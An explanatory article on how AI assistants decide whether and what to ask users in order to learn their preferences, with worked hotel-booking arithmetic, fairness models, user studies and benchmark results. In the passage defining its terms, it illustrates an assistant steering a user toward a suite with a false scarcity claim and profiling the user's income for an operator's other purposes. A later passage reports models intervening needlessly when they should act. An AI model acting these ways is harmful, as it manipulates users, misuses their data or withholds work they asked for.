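# How far an AI assistant should go in questioning users to learn their preferences

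## What an assistant does not know about its user, and how it can find out

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or offering choices. Tailors and travel agents do it routinely. AI assistants use a language model to answer requests made in plain words and, increasingly, to carry them out. They also have to elicit preferences, because people rarely put everything that matters into a request.

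Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel in Lisbon for three nights. The assistant knows the city and the dates, and it can search several hundred hotels priced from €40 to €900 a night. The user hasn't given a budget, which is the detail that would shorten the list most.

Useful requests normally leave most details implicit. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) notes that a request to an image generator would grow to the scale of the picture if it specified every detail. Problems arise when a request leaves out the wrong details.

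The missing budget could be a constraint or a preference. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with someone buying a smart lock. Installation within a week is a hard constraint, so a plan that breaks it is wrong. Whether the buyer installs the lock or hires someone is a preference, and either can meet the deadline. In Lisbon, if the user has only €300 for all three nights, the budget is a constraint, and a room at €150 a night breaks it. If the user could pay €150 a night but would rather spend the money on dinners, the budget is a preference.

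### Guessing, inferring, asking

The assistant can fill the gap by guessing from what most people want. For example, it might book a well-reviewed, mid-priced hotel near the centre and report back. Every answer from a language model contains guesses like this, and most are welcome. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a picture of a flag next to the Eiffel Tower and presumably wants a French one. They liken generative models to decompression software, which expands a short description. Users get a result slightly off their ideal for far less effort, which is a good trade-off for many of them.

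Guessing from what most people want works less well for people with unusual tastes. Park and colleagues describe travellers who fall into rough types, some on a tight budget and some after luxury, and warn that guesses drawn from the whole population will lean towards the majority. Suppose 80 of every 100 visitors to Lisbon would be content with the mid-priced room. An assistant that always guesses mid-priced will be right 80 times, but the 20 errors will fall on the poorest and the richest travellers, trip after trip.

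Another way is silent inference, which means drawing a conclusion about a user from words or behaviour without asking. The assistant may draw on the wording of a request ("somewhere decent, nothing silly") or on its memory, the store of facts and conclusions about a user that it carries from one conversation to the next. If memory holds a hostel booking from last spring, the assistant may conclude that this user travels cheaply. Silent inference takes no effort from the user and fits the individual better than a guess based on what most users want. But the conclusion may be wrong, perhaps because a friend chose the hostel or because the Lisbon trip is for a wedding anniversary, and the user does not see the inference happen and so has no occasion to correct it.

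The assistant can also ask. "What would you like to spend per night?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the user can see what the assistant is trying to learn. The assistant can learn much the same thing by showing three rooms at €90, €160 and €300 and letting the user pick. In Park and colleagues' model, asking helps because each side has information the other lacks. The assistant has a general idea of what visitors like and what the city offers, while the user knows their own tastes but not the city.

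That split also explains why the obvious question sometimes fails. Someone who has never been to Lisbon may not know what a decent room there costs, and so can't give a sensible figure. A more concrete question can work better. Park and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to tell an assistant whether an email is "polite" but readily say whether it should open with a salutation.

In practice, assistants mix these methods. An assistant that asks "Around €100 a night, as last time?" has inferred the user's budget from memory and is letting the user correct it.

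### What there is to find out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". For the booking, "subjective" means that the evaluation is the user's own, even if it differs from the reviews. "Comparative" means that it ranks one option against another, so "likes cheap hotels" is incomplete until the assistant knows what the user would trade for a lower price, as in "would take a €90 room by the airport over a €160 room in the old town".

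People's preferences also depend on what they plan to do with the thing they choose. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Similarly, a person can value the same hotel room differently as a place to sleep between conference sessions than as the setting for an anniversary.

A person can choose without having a complete set of preferences. Someone who knows which of five objects they like best doesn't need to rank the other four. Similarly, an assistant booking a room can do the job well while knowing almost nothing about its user's tastes.

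A preference is easiest to discover when the user knows it but has not stated it. For example, a user with a firm spending limit of €120 may forget to mention it, and the assistant can learn it by asking one plain question.

A preference is harder to learn when the user discovers it only on seeing the options. A traveller might ask for a room "as cheap as possible", then see a €130 room on a quiet courtyard beside a €95 room over a bar and realise that quiet matters more to them than €35. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper about writing tools, describes a writer who could not have said beforehand that a message should be warmer or less deferential, but recognises the wish once the tool displays warmth as something to adjust. Interface designers call this principle "recognition over recall". In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trace the observation to studies of information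 seeking from 1968 and 1982. They add that people may also lack the vocabulary for what they need, as when a traveller doesn't ask for "half board" because they have never met the term.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls such preferences "fuzzy". People don't fully know what they want, and they describe it too broadly. For example, a reader who enjoys articles about tennis may follow professional tennis or want to improve their serve.

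Finally, the preference may not exist yet, as when the user has never considered whether a river view is worth €40 a night. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic argued from two decades of research that people often construct preferences while answering. He illustrated this with a baseball joke borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which one umpire calls pitches as they are, another calls them as he sees them, and a third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The first is like people who know the multiplication table, the second is like people who report their body temperature with some error, and the third is like people who form a preference when asked for it.

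The last two cases correspond to two kinds of gap in a person's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some gaps close in exactly one way once the person reflects or learns more, while others could close in several ways, and nothing about the person determines which. A few never close. The entry's example is someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda. But discovery and construction look the same to the assistant. When the user hesitates, sees the courtyard room and says yes, the assistant can't tell from that answer whether the user wanted quiet all along.

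### Four questions about one booking

A *clarifying question* is one whose answer the assistant needs to carry out the current request, such as "What is the most you would like to pay per night?"

In *adaptive probing*, an assistant asks a series of questions, choosing each one based on the user's answers so far. For example, after a user turns down a room, the assistant might ask, "You passed over the cheaper room by the station. Was it the noise or the distance?" The reply then determines what the assistant asks next. Because each question depends on earlier answers, a single question isn't enough to show that the assistant is probing adaptively.

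If an assistant booking a trip asks "What do you do for a living, and do you own your home?", it may be *profiling* its user, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person beyond what the present task needs. The answers would help it predict how much the user can spend in general, on this trip and later ones, but it needs only a price for the booking. Park and colleagues note that people may not want to reveal their exact financial status, which is one reason the assistant in their model asks about features of the trip and never about the type of traveller. An assistant can also profile a user without asking questions, for example by inferring from a few messages that the user is short of money and storing that conclusion for other purposes.

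An assistant that says "Most couples treat themselves to the river suite. Shall I hold it for you?" is *steering*, which means shaping a user's preferences or choices towards an end the user did not set. That end may come from the *operator*, the business that deploys the developer's model to its own users, which could be a hotel chain that earns more from suites. If the assistant adds that only one suite remains when there are twelve, the dialogue has become a *deceptive design pattern* (also called a dark pattern), an interface or dialogue built to get people to do what they would not choose if well informed.

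Steering may or may not change what a user wants. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants that the interaction causes, as when a user who did not care about the river ends up wanting a view of it. This can happen without bad intent, since even a neutral question about views may be enough to make the user care about them.

These terms overlap because they describe different features of a dialogue. "Clarifying" concerns what the task needs, "adaptive" how the assistant selects its questions, "profiling" what happens to the answers, and "steering" whose purpose the exchange serves. So the harmless question about price per night can become part of profiling after the user has answered it, even though the user saw the same words. The assistant clarifies the request if it uses the figure to choose a room, but the operator is profiling the user if it files the figure as a sign of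 income and consults it when the same person looks for insurance.

Two further quantities measure how much a question accomplishes, and a question can score high on one and low on the other. *Information gain* is the expected fall in uncertainty from an answer, measured in bits; a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely brings one bit. The *value of a question*, which decision theory defines exactly, is the expected improvement in the result from knowing the answer, minus the burden of asking. If half of all travellers want feather pillows and half want foam, asking a traveller which they prefer brings one bit, as much as any yes-or-no question about price could. But if every hotel on the list stocks both, the answer cannot change the booking, so asking wastes the user's time.

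The value of a question also depends on the purpose of the request. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a user asking for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The question about the wood is worth asking if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, though it would otherwise seem the sillier of the two.

### Where the subject comes from

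Researchers were asking people systematically about their preferences before computers could do it. Decision analysts, building on the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, interviewed clients about hypothetical trade-offs and turned the answers into numbers. From the 1970s, market researchers had shoppers choose between imaginary products that differed in price and features, and used the choices to work out how much each feature was worth. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers took up a similar problem under the name of active learning, in which a program picks the unlabelled example whose label would teach it most and asks a person to label it. Recommender systems mostly inferred tastes from clicks and purchases instead, which is difficult with new users because the system has no data about them (the "cold start" problem). With language models,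 designers no longer have to fix the form of the questions in advance, as they did with the older questioning methods. Li and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that active learning could only question people about examples, while people could say anything in a written prompt but weren't asked questions in return. A language model could ask questions and let people answer freely, for instance about which hobbies they enjoy and why. More recent systems combine this flexibility with the older mathematical methods. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a system that holds a conversation about investments, keeps a running statistical estimate of what the user wants, and uses that estimate to choose each question.

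### Too few questions, and too many

Users and researchers make two opposite complaints about assistants' questions. One is that assistants guess when they should ask. Caswell (2026), in *Local AI taught me a better way to use ChatGPT*, recommends a prompting trick to make the chatbot stop guessing and ask better questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, object that models can recognise a question such as "Who was the president?" as ambiguous when told to look for ambiguity, but otherwise answer it by assuming a year without telling the user. They suspect that training is to blame, because the people who rate answers reward what looks helpful, and a confident answer looks more helpful than a question.

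Su and Cardie worked with models that are now several generations old, none newer than GPT-4.1, and Zheng and colleagues write that assistants increasingly ask before they answer. But Wen and colleagues still raise the complaint in October 2026 about deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. When a request lacks a detail, these agents tend to fill it in from patterns learned in training, often even after identifying the gap. This failure is hard to catch because a report can cite its sources properly and still answer a question the user did not have. In the Lisbon example, an assistant could similarly confirm a reservation for the right nights at a price the user cannot afford.

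The opposite complaint is that assistants ask more than the task needs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to prevent this through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. In the version for Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026 and quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic writes that when only minor details are missing, people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Park and colleagues explain that if stating every preference took no effort, users would have done it in their first message. Asking them questions therefore makes them do some of the work they were trying to avoid.

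*LHAW* (2026), a method for testing agents on long tasks from which researchers have removed details, divides excessive questioning into three faults. An assistant booking a hotel asks a redundant question if it asks about the price twice, and an unnecessary one if it asks how many nights the user will stay when the request said three. The third fault, "excessive cost", applies when an agent has asked at least three questions and the result has improved too little to justify them. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge whether an assistant asked too much or too little. It can do both in a single booking, for example by asking about the pillows, the floor and the view and then choosing the price without asking.

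## When a clarifying question is worth asking

A clarifying question is worth asking when its value is above zero. Decision theory defines that value as a subtraction:

*value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now − cost of asking*

Utility is a number that measures how good a result is for the user. The assistant calculates an action's expected utility by averaging its utility over the things the user might want, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

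### One question about one hotel

Suppose the assistant has narrowed the Lisbon search to two hotels, one modest and one upmarket, and puts the chance that the user wants the modest one at 60%. The right hotel is worth 10 to this user. The wrong one is worth 4, since it is still somewhere to sleep. Booking the modest hotel without asking has an expected utility of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

Without asking, the assistant should book the modest hotel, which has an expected utility of 7.6, compared with 6.4 for the upmarket one. If it asks and the user answers truthfully, it books the right hotel either way, for a utility of 10. Asking therefore adds 10 − 7.6 = 2.4 points, before subtracting the bother of answering. If answering bothers the user as much as losing one point of utility, the assistant should ask.

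Now suppose the assistant remembers several of the user's earlier trips and is 95% sure about the modest hotel. Guessing yields 9.7, so the question is worth only 0.3, and the same small nuisance outweighs it. The assistant should book the modest hotel, even though it will be wrong for one such user in twenty.

With two options, the value of a question, before subtracting the burden of asking, is the chance that the guess is wrong times the value lost if it is (0.4 × 6 at 60% confidence and 0.05 × 6 at 95%). If the wrong hotel were worth 9 instead of 4, the question would be worth only 0.4 at 60% confidence by the same calculation, although its information gain would still be 0.97 bits.

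The calculation assumes that the user answers accurately, but one who doesn't know Lisbon prices may not. Suppose only 80% of such users name the class that suits them. At 60% confidence, the question is then worth 1.2, half as much as before. At 95% it is worth nothing, because the assistant should book the modest hotel whatever the user answers. Out of 1,000 such users, 190 would say "upmarket" but want the modest hotel, and only 40 would say "upmarket" and mean it.

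A good compromise also lowers the value of asking. If the assistant finds a mid-priced hotel that either kind of user would rate at 8, it can secure 8 without asking, so the question is worth 2. If both kinds would rate it at 10, the question is worth nothing. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) turn this last case into a rule that an assistant needs no answer if one action suits every preference the user might have. In their example, a group choosing an apartment has left one preference unsettled, but the same apartment is best either way. The rule is easy to check because it needs no probabilities. It is also strict, since an assistant that is 95% sure of the modest hotel would still have to ask.

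### Where the measure comes from

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues trace the idea to work by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956 and the decision analyst Ronald Howard in 1966. Lindley scored an experiment by its information gain. In his "information value theory", Howard valued information by how much it would improve a decision. His example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rival's bid.

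In 2000, the computer scientists Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr took the arithmetic Howard had applied to a company's uncertainty about the world and applied it to uncertainty about what a person wants. Their program begins with a probability distribution over the person's utilities, perhaps learned from similar people. It asks the question with the highest value and stops once the expected loss from deciding immediately falls below a set threshold. Craig Boutilier studied how to plan sequences of questions. In 2006, he and his colleagues developed a version without probabilities, in which the program asks questions to reduce the worst loss its recommendation could cause. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, later researchers used the idea to rank possible questions about posts on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, by how informative the answers were likely to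 be.

People follow something like this arithmetic without being taught it. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer was after. When they couldn't tell what the customer wanted, they tended to read out the whole list if it was short, and asked more often if it was long.

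In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before obeying a friend's instruction, such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet". Going from one cabinet to two raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but adding a third didn't raise it further. People were also more likely to ask when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, though this effect was smaller. The formula only partly predicts these results. A third cabinet raises the chance of a wrong guess from one half to two thirds, so it should have made people more likely to ask. People seem to respond more to being unsure at all than to their degree of uncertainty.

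### When one answer informs many guesses

A hotel booking involves more than one preference, and the answer to one question often hints at others. Park and colleagues built a model around this. Each user has *n* preferences, and each preference is a yes or a no. Users come from two clusters, such as budget and luxury travellers. In one cluster every preference starts as a no and in the other as a yes. Each preference then flips with probability *p*, which is the noise in the model, so a budget traveller may still splurge on one dinner. The assistant knows the size of the clusters and the noise, but not which cluster this user belongs to. It asks about *k* preferences, guesses the rest and makes *B* errors. The user's utility is

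*U = n − k − B*

The user loses one point by answering a question, the same as for a wrong guess. A guess would lose at most half a point on average, so learning one preference is never enough to justify a question. A question can be worth asking only if the answer also reveals something about preferences that the assistant doesn't ask about.

Take two clusters of equal size. An assistant that asks nothing gets half the preferences right, for an expected utility of *n*/2. If it asks one question, it can fill in the other *n* − 1 preferences with the same answer. Each of these guesses is right if the revealed preference and the guessed one both kept their starting value or both flipped, which happens with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected utility is then

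(*n* − 1) × (1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*))

This exceeds *n*/2 when *p*(1 − *p*) < (*n* − 2)/(4(*n* − 1)), or equivalently when

*p* < ½ × (1 − 1/√(*n* − 1))

With three preferences, asking one question is better than asking none if the noise is below about 0.146. With ten, the limit rises to 1/3 because the answer informs nine guesses instead of two. For example, with ten preferences and noise of 0.1, one question raises expected utility from 5 to 7.38. If the noise is 0.4, the question lowers expected utility to 4.68, because a traveller's taste in hotels is too weak a guide to their taste in restaurants.

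Clusters of unequal size make guessing safer. Suppose 90% of users belong to the majority and there is no noise. An assistant that asks nothing assumes everyone is in the majority and achieves an average of 0.9*n*. With one question, it learns the user's cluster for certain and achieves *n* − 1. Asking therefore does better only if *n* is greater than 10.

Noise can make a single question not worth asking. At noise levels of 0.1 or higher, an unusual answer is at least as likely to come from a majority user with one odd taste as from a member of the minority, so one answer can't justify changing the guess, though two unusual answers can. Park and colleagues find that with 30 preferences, more than one question may be worthwhile at intermediate levels of noise and majority size.

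### The case for asking on grounds of fairness

Average utility doesn't show which users are harmed by wrong guesses. Suppose there are 100 users, with a 90% majority, no noise and ten preferences. If the assistant asks nobody, 90 users get a utility of 10 and the other ten get zero, because every guess about them is wrong. If it asks everyone one question, all 100 get 9. The total is 900 in both cases, so an assistant that maximises average utility has no reason to prefer either. With nine preferences, it would choose not to ask, which saves 90 users one question but leaves the other ten with nothing.

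The fairness argument for asking is that a question puts a small burden on every user but spares a few of them a much larger one. The assistant can't question only those few, because it doesn't know who they are until they answer.

Park and colleagues build this concern into the model with a parameter, γ, for aversion to inequality. They raise each user's utility to the power 1 − γ, average the results and divide by 1 − γ. At γ = 0 this is ordinary average utility. As γ grows, users with low utility count for more, until only the worst-off user matters. The assistant also starts to hedge its guesses, for example by putting a few cheap activities into an expensive itinerary, instead of assuming that everything about the user fits one cluster.

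More concern for inequality doesn't always justify asking more questions. With 25 preferences, equal clusters and noise of 0.1, the best number of questions rises from four at γ = 2 to six at γ = 5, then falls to two at γ = 10. With any noise, some user may have tastes that contradict every remaining guess, and further questions lower that user's score without ruling out the bad outcome.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on real preferences, using existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. They counted each person's top two as favourites and simulated an assistant that had to identify all ten preferences, with a penalty of 0.3 per question. Average utility was highest with four questions. When inequality was weighted heavily, the best number was nine (γ = 5) or ten (γ = 10).

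The last two figures are weaker evidence for heavy questioning than they appear. Everyone has exactly two favourites, so the tenth answer can be worked out from the other nine. An assistant that asked nothing and guessed "not a favourite" ten times would make two errors per person, giving everyone a utility of 8, compared with 7 if it asked all ten questions. The test also required the assistant to learn a person's whole list of likes and dislikes, while someone ordering lunch needs only one good suggestion.

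Three assumptions limit the fairness argument. The first is that the model treats each question as equally burdensome for every user, although answering is harder for some people, such as those typing in a second language. This difference matters more when the assistant asks many questions for small gains than when one answer prevents many errors. In the ten-preference example, a minority user who finds answering three times as burdensome still goes from 0 to 7.

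The model also requires the assistant to know how preferences vary across the population. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's data may be incomplete or biased. If the assistant in the hotel example thinks 95% of users want the modest hotel but the true figure is 80%, it will value the question at 0.3 when it is worth 1.2. The assistant is most likely to make this mistake with the groups the argument is meant to protect, because they rarely appear in the data.

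Finally, this measure of a question's burden includes the effort of answering but not the privacy risk, which depends on what happens to the answer later. The fairness argument is strongest for a single, easy question whose answer prevents many errors and reveals little about the user beyond the task.

### What users say about the burden

Each question carries an assumed penalty of 1 in the model and 0.3 in the sushi test. Studies of users give some idea of the real burden, at least for short exchanges.

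Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip to New York. Half of them first answered two questions per task, each with two options, and the other half received a recommendation straight away. Those who answered questions rated the extra effort at 2.8 on a seven-point scale, and only 17% agreed that answering was an added effort. They also felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9) and were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9) than the other half.

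Less visibly, the questions also made people more likely to accept faulty recommendations. In two of each participant's three tasks, the researchers had planted one error that broke a stated requirement. For the New York trip, the hotel had to cost less than $360 including mandatory fees. The assistant might ask whether the user preferred a quiet hotel or a central one, and then recommend a quiet hotel at $339 plus a $45 fee, or $384 in total. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among those who had not. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% otherwise.

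This readiness to accept is partly a benefit, because people also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% against 61%). The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a recommendation tailored to the answers. Even so, the usual formula counts the seconds spent answering but not the risk that the user will check the result less carefully afterwards.

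People may tolerate more questions when they care more about the answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google, 2025) studied 163 people who brought their own health questions to a chatbot. In one round of interviews, a version of the chatbot asked at least four questions before answering. Across the interviews, participants valued being asked for context even when it delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison with 130 people, a chatbot trained to seek context scored better than an ordinary one on helpfulness, relevance and even efficiency. But it showed its best answer so far in a side panel while it asked, so users had something useful to read before the questions ended. The ratings also measured people's opinions of the conversation, and people can't easily judge whether medical advice is right.

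Neither study supports long interviews about small matters. Zheng and colleagues tested two multiple-choice questions with people, most of whom used AI weekly or daily, and Sayres and colleagues recruited people with a health concern they wanted to discuss.

### How well models judge when to ask

Early chatbots rarely asked clarifying questions. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) classified 600 requests from a public collection of conversations and found that over 23% lacked information essential to a good answer. GPT-4, then the leading model, tended to answer these directly or hedge with a long reply covering many possibilities. The researchers suspected that training caused this, as Su and Cardie later did, and pointed out that people who rate single replies never see the better answer a question would have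 led to.

Su and Cardie measured the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. Most of their ten models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when told to look for them, but when just told to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The models asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages, although you can't tell from a passage about several presidents, for example, which one the user meant.

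Newer models show the same habit with ordinary requests. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, November 2026) describes *VagueBench*, a test made by removing details from real requests to a commercial assistant. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. Larger models did not consistently ask more than smaller ones.

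The researchers then tried to correct the habit in a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, first by telling it to ask more and then by training it.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the request is vaguest | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Told to ask more | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained on when to ask | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask nearly as often when it already had everything it needed as when it didn't. Training worked much better. The reward was based on how much of the missing information the final answer covered, minus a penalty for each turn, which is close to the value of a question. The test favors asking, however, because it treats asking as correct for every vague request, and its simulated user always answers a relevant question and never gets bored or leaves.

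When a model is told to consider asking as one of its options, the opposite failure appears, and it sometimes doesn't act when it should. Li, Lin and colleagues gave models 4,320 problems, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, and used software to work out the correct response to each. The model should act in half of them, and in the rest it should either ask a question or, if no solution existed, propose changing a requirement. GPT-6-Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them in cases where it should have acted. It failed to act in 14% of those cases and chose the wrong response in less than 1% of the others. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them in cases where it should have acted.

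Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never asked about vague requests in *VagueBench*, yet it often intervened needlessly in one class of problems in this test. The same model can therefore seem to ask too little or too much, depending on how the task is presented.

When Li, Lin and colleagues spelled out exactly what each kind of response had to contain, the share of pairs in which Astra made both decisions correctly rose from 77% to 98% on a separate set of 540 matched pairs of problems. The wording of the instructions therefore caused much of Astra's needless intervention, and a developer or operator can change that wording.

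Developers also need a way to identify which requests deserve a question without labelling thousands of them by hand. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, give the same request to several models and group the answers by meaning. If the answers fall into many groups, the request is probably ambiguous. But disagreement measures uncertainty, not stakes, so it can't establish the value of a question. Yang and colleagues note that models may disagree about a request that any of several reasonable answers would satisfy, or agree on an answer to a request that lacks something essential. They therefore add a model that judges whether important information is missing, and use the combined verdicts to train a single model.

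On long tasks, the value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Gulati and colleagues gave agents 84 tasks with a detail missing and supplied the detail at different points in the work. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as high as having it from the start. Learning it three tenths of the way through raised it only to 50%, and by seven tenths it no longer helped. Information about which data to use stayed useful longer, until about halfway, but supplying it near the end left agents worse off than never supplying it. The groups of tasks were small, so the exact percentages are rough, but the pattern makes sense because an answer can't undo work already done on a wrong assumption.

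Agents timed their questions poorly. When three models could ask at any point, in 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through a session and Claude 50%, by which point learning the goal would have made little difference. In *LHAW*, from which Gulati and colleagues drew their tasks, a model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 had asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything.

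## Choosing each question from the answers before it

An assistant that can ask several questions has to decide which to ask first, and whether the answer makes the others unnecessary. In adaptive probing, it does this by repeating a loop:

1. Give each thing the user might want a probability.
2. Work out the information gain of every question it could ask.
3. Ask the question with the highest gain.
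4. Revise the probabilities in light of the answer.
5. Go back to step 2, or stop if it has used up its questions or none of the rest is worth the bother.

### One round, in bits

The assistant measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when it is sure what the user wants, one bit when two possibilities are equally likely, and two bits when four are. The formula is

*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

where *p* is the probability of each possibility. Suppose that half the users of the Lisbon assistant travel for work, a quarter as couples, an eighth as families and an eighth as backpackers. Its uncertainty about a new user is

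½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

It could ask, "Are you travelling for work?" Half the time the answer is yes, and no uncertainty remains. If the answer is no, the chance of a couple rises to a half, and the chances of a family and of a backpacker rise to a quarter each, which leaves 1.5 bits. On average 0.75 bits remain, so the question gains 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no question can. The assistant therefore asks it first, and can stop if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, its best next question is whether the user is travelling as a couple, which gains another bit. With a fixed questionnaire, business travellers would be asked that second question too.

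As with the choice of pillows, the most informative question may still be useless for the booking. Suppose the assistant is choosing between a central hotel and a hostel. The hotel is worth 10 to everyone except backpackers, who can't afford it and get 0. The hostel is worth 10 to backpackers and 2 to everyone else. Without asking anything, the assistant should book the hotel, for an expected utility of 8.75. If it learns that the user isn't travelling for work, the hotel is still better, at 7.5 against 4 for the hostel. Asking whether the trip is for work therefore gains a full bit but can't change the booking, so its value is zero before counting the bother of answering. Asking "Can you pay more than €100 a night?" gains only 0.54 bits, but it identifies the backpackers and raises expected utility to 10, so it is worth 1.25 before counting that bother.

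Researchers often use information gain anyway, because they can calculate it without knowing how much each kind of user would like each result. Looking only one question ahead can also mislead, because, as Pranav M R and colleagues point out, a question with little value of its own may make a later one useful.

Real answers are also less clear-cut than yes or no. Suppose the assistant shows two rooms, and backpackers pick the cheaper one 90% of the time while other travellers pick it 20% of the time. If the user picks the cheaper room, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of a backpacker:

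(0.125 × 0.9) / (0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.2) = 0.39

The chance has tripled, but the hotel is still the slightly better option, at 6.1 against 5.1, so the assistant has reason to ask something else. Because the choice is an unreliable sign, showing the rooms gains only 0.18 bits of information, a third of what asking directly about price would gain from someone who answers accurately.

### Letting a language model pick the questions

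To run this loop, a designer has to list the possible users and questions beforehand. In 2023, Li and colleagues used a method called generative active task elicitation, which doesn't need these lists. They gave GPT-4 the conversation so far and a description of the subject, and instructed it to ask something informative and easy to answer. GPT-4 could adapt to the user's answers, but the method didn't involve calculating any probabilities.

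The experiment had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Some participants spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked them open questions or yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead, and on the first subject, some labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had told it. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 80% and the person said yes, it scored 0.8.

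GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers also counted how early in the five minutes the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects. But each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 participants, and the advantage over other methods was statistically significant only for some comparisons about articles and email addresses. Participants mostly found the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and the researchers saw no sign that questioning had shifted people's preferences.

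For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This could be chance, but some participants had described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A concrete example can expose that kind of mistake, whereas asking the person to restate the rule probably wouldn't.

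### Putting the probabilities back

Prompting a model to ask informative questions doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) collected complaints from people GPT-4 had questioned this way. One said the chatbot kept repeating the same question, and another said it ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

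Their own system, OPEN, divides the work between GPT-4 and a statistical model. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The statistical model keeps a large set of imaginary readers, each with their own weights on the ten features. It scores all 990 possible comparisons between two articles with two features each and picks the one with the highest information gain. GPT-4 then puts the comparison into words and makes up two articles to illustrate it.

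To learn from the answer, the model needs to know how likely each imaginary reader was to give it. A reader's score for an article is the sum of their weights on its features, and the chance that they choose article A over article B is

*P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% with a lead of one point. After each answer, the readers who would probably have given it get more weight, and the model draws a new set of readers that resemble them.

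About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN predicted their choices best. Accuracy fell when GPT-4 picked the comparisons. It also fell when GPT-4 made the predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions, so part of OPEN's advantage came from making better use of the answers. The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features themselves, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. That fits with the participant who misdescribed their rule about email addresses.

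When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions did far better than comparisons of either kind. A choice between two articles conveys at most one bit of information, while someone describing their hobbies can convey much more. OPEN's statistical model can't use open-ended answers like these.

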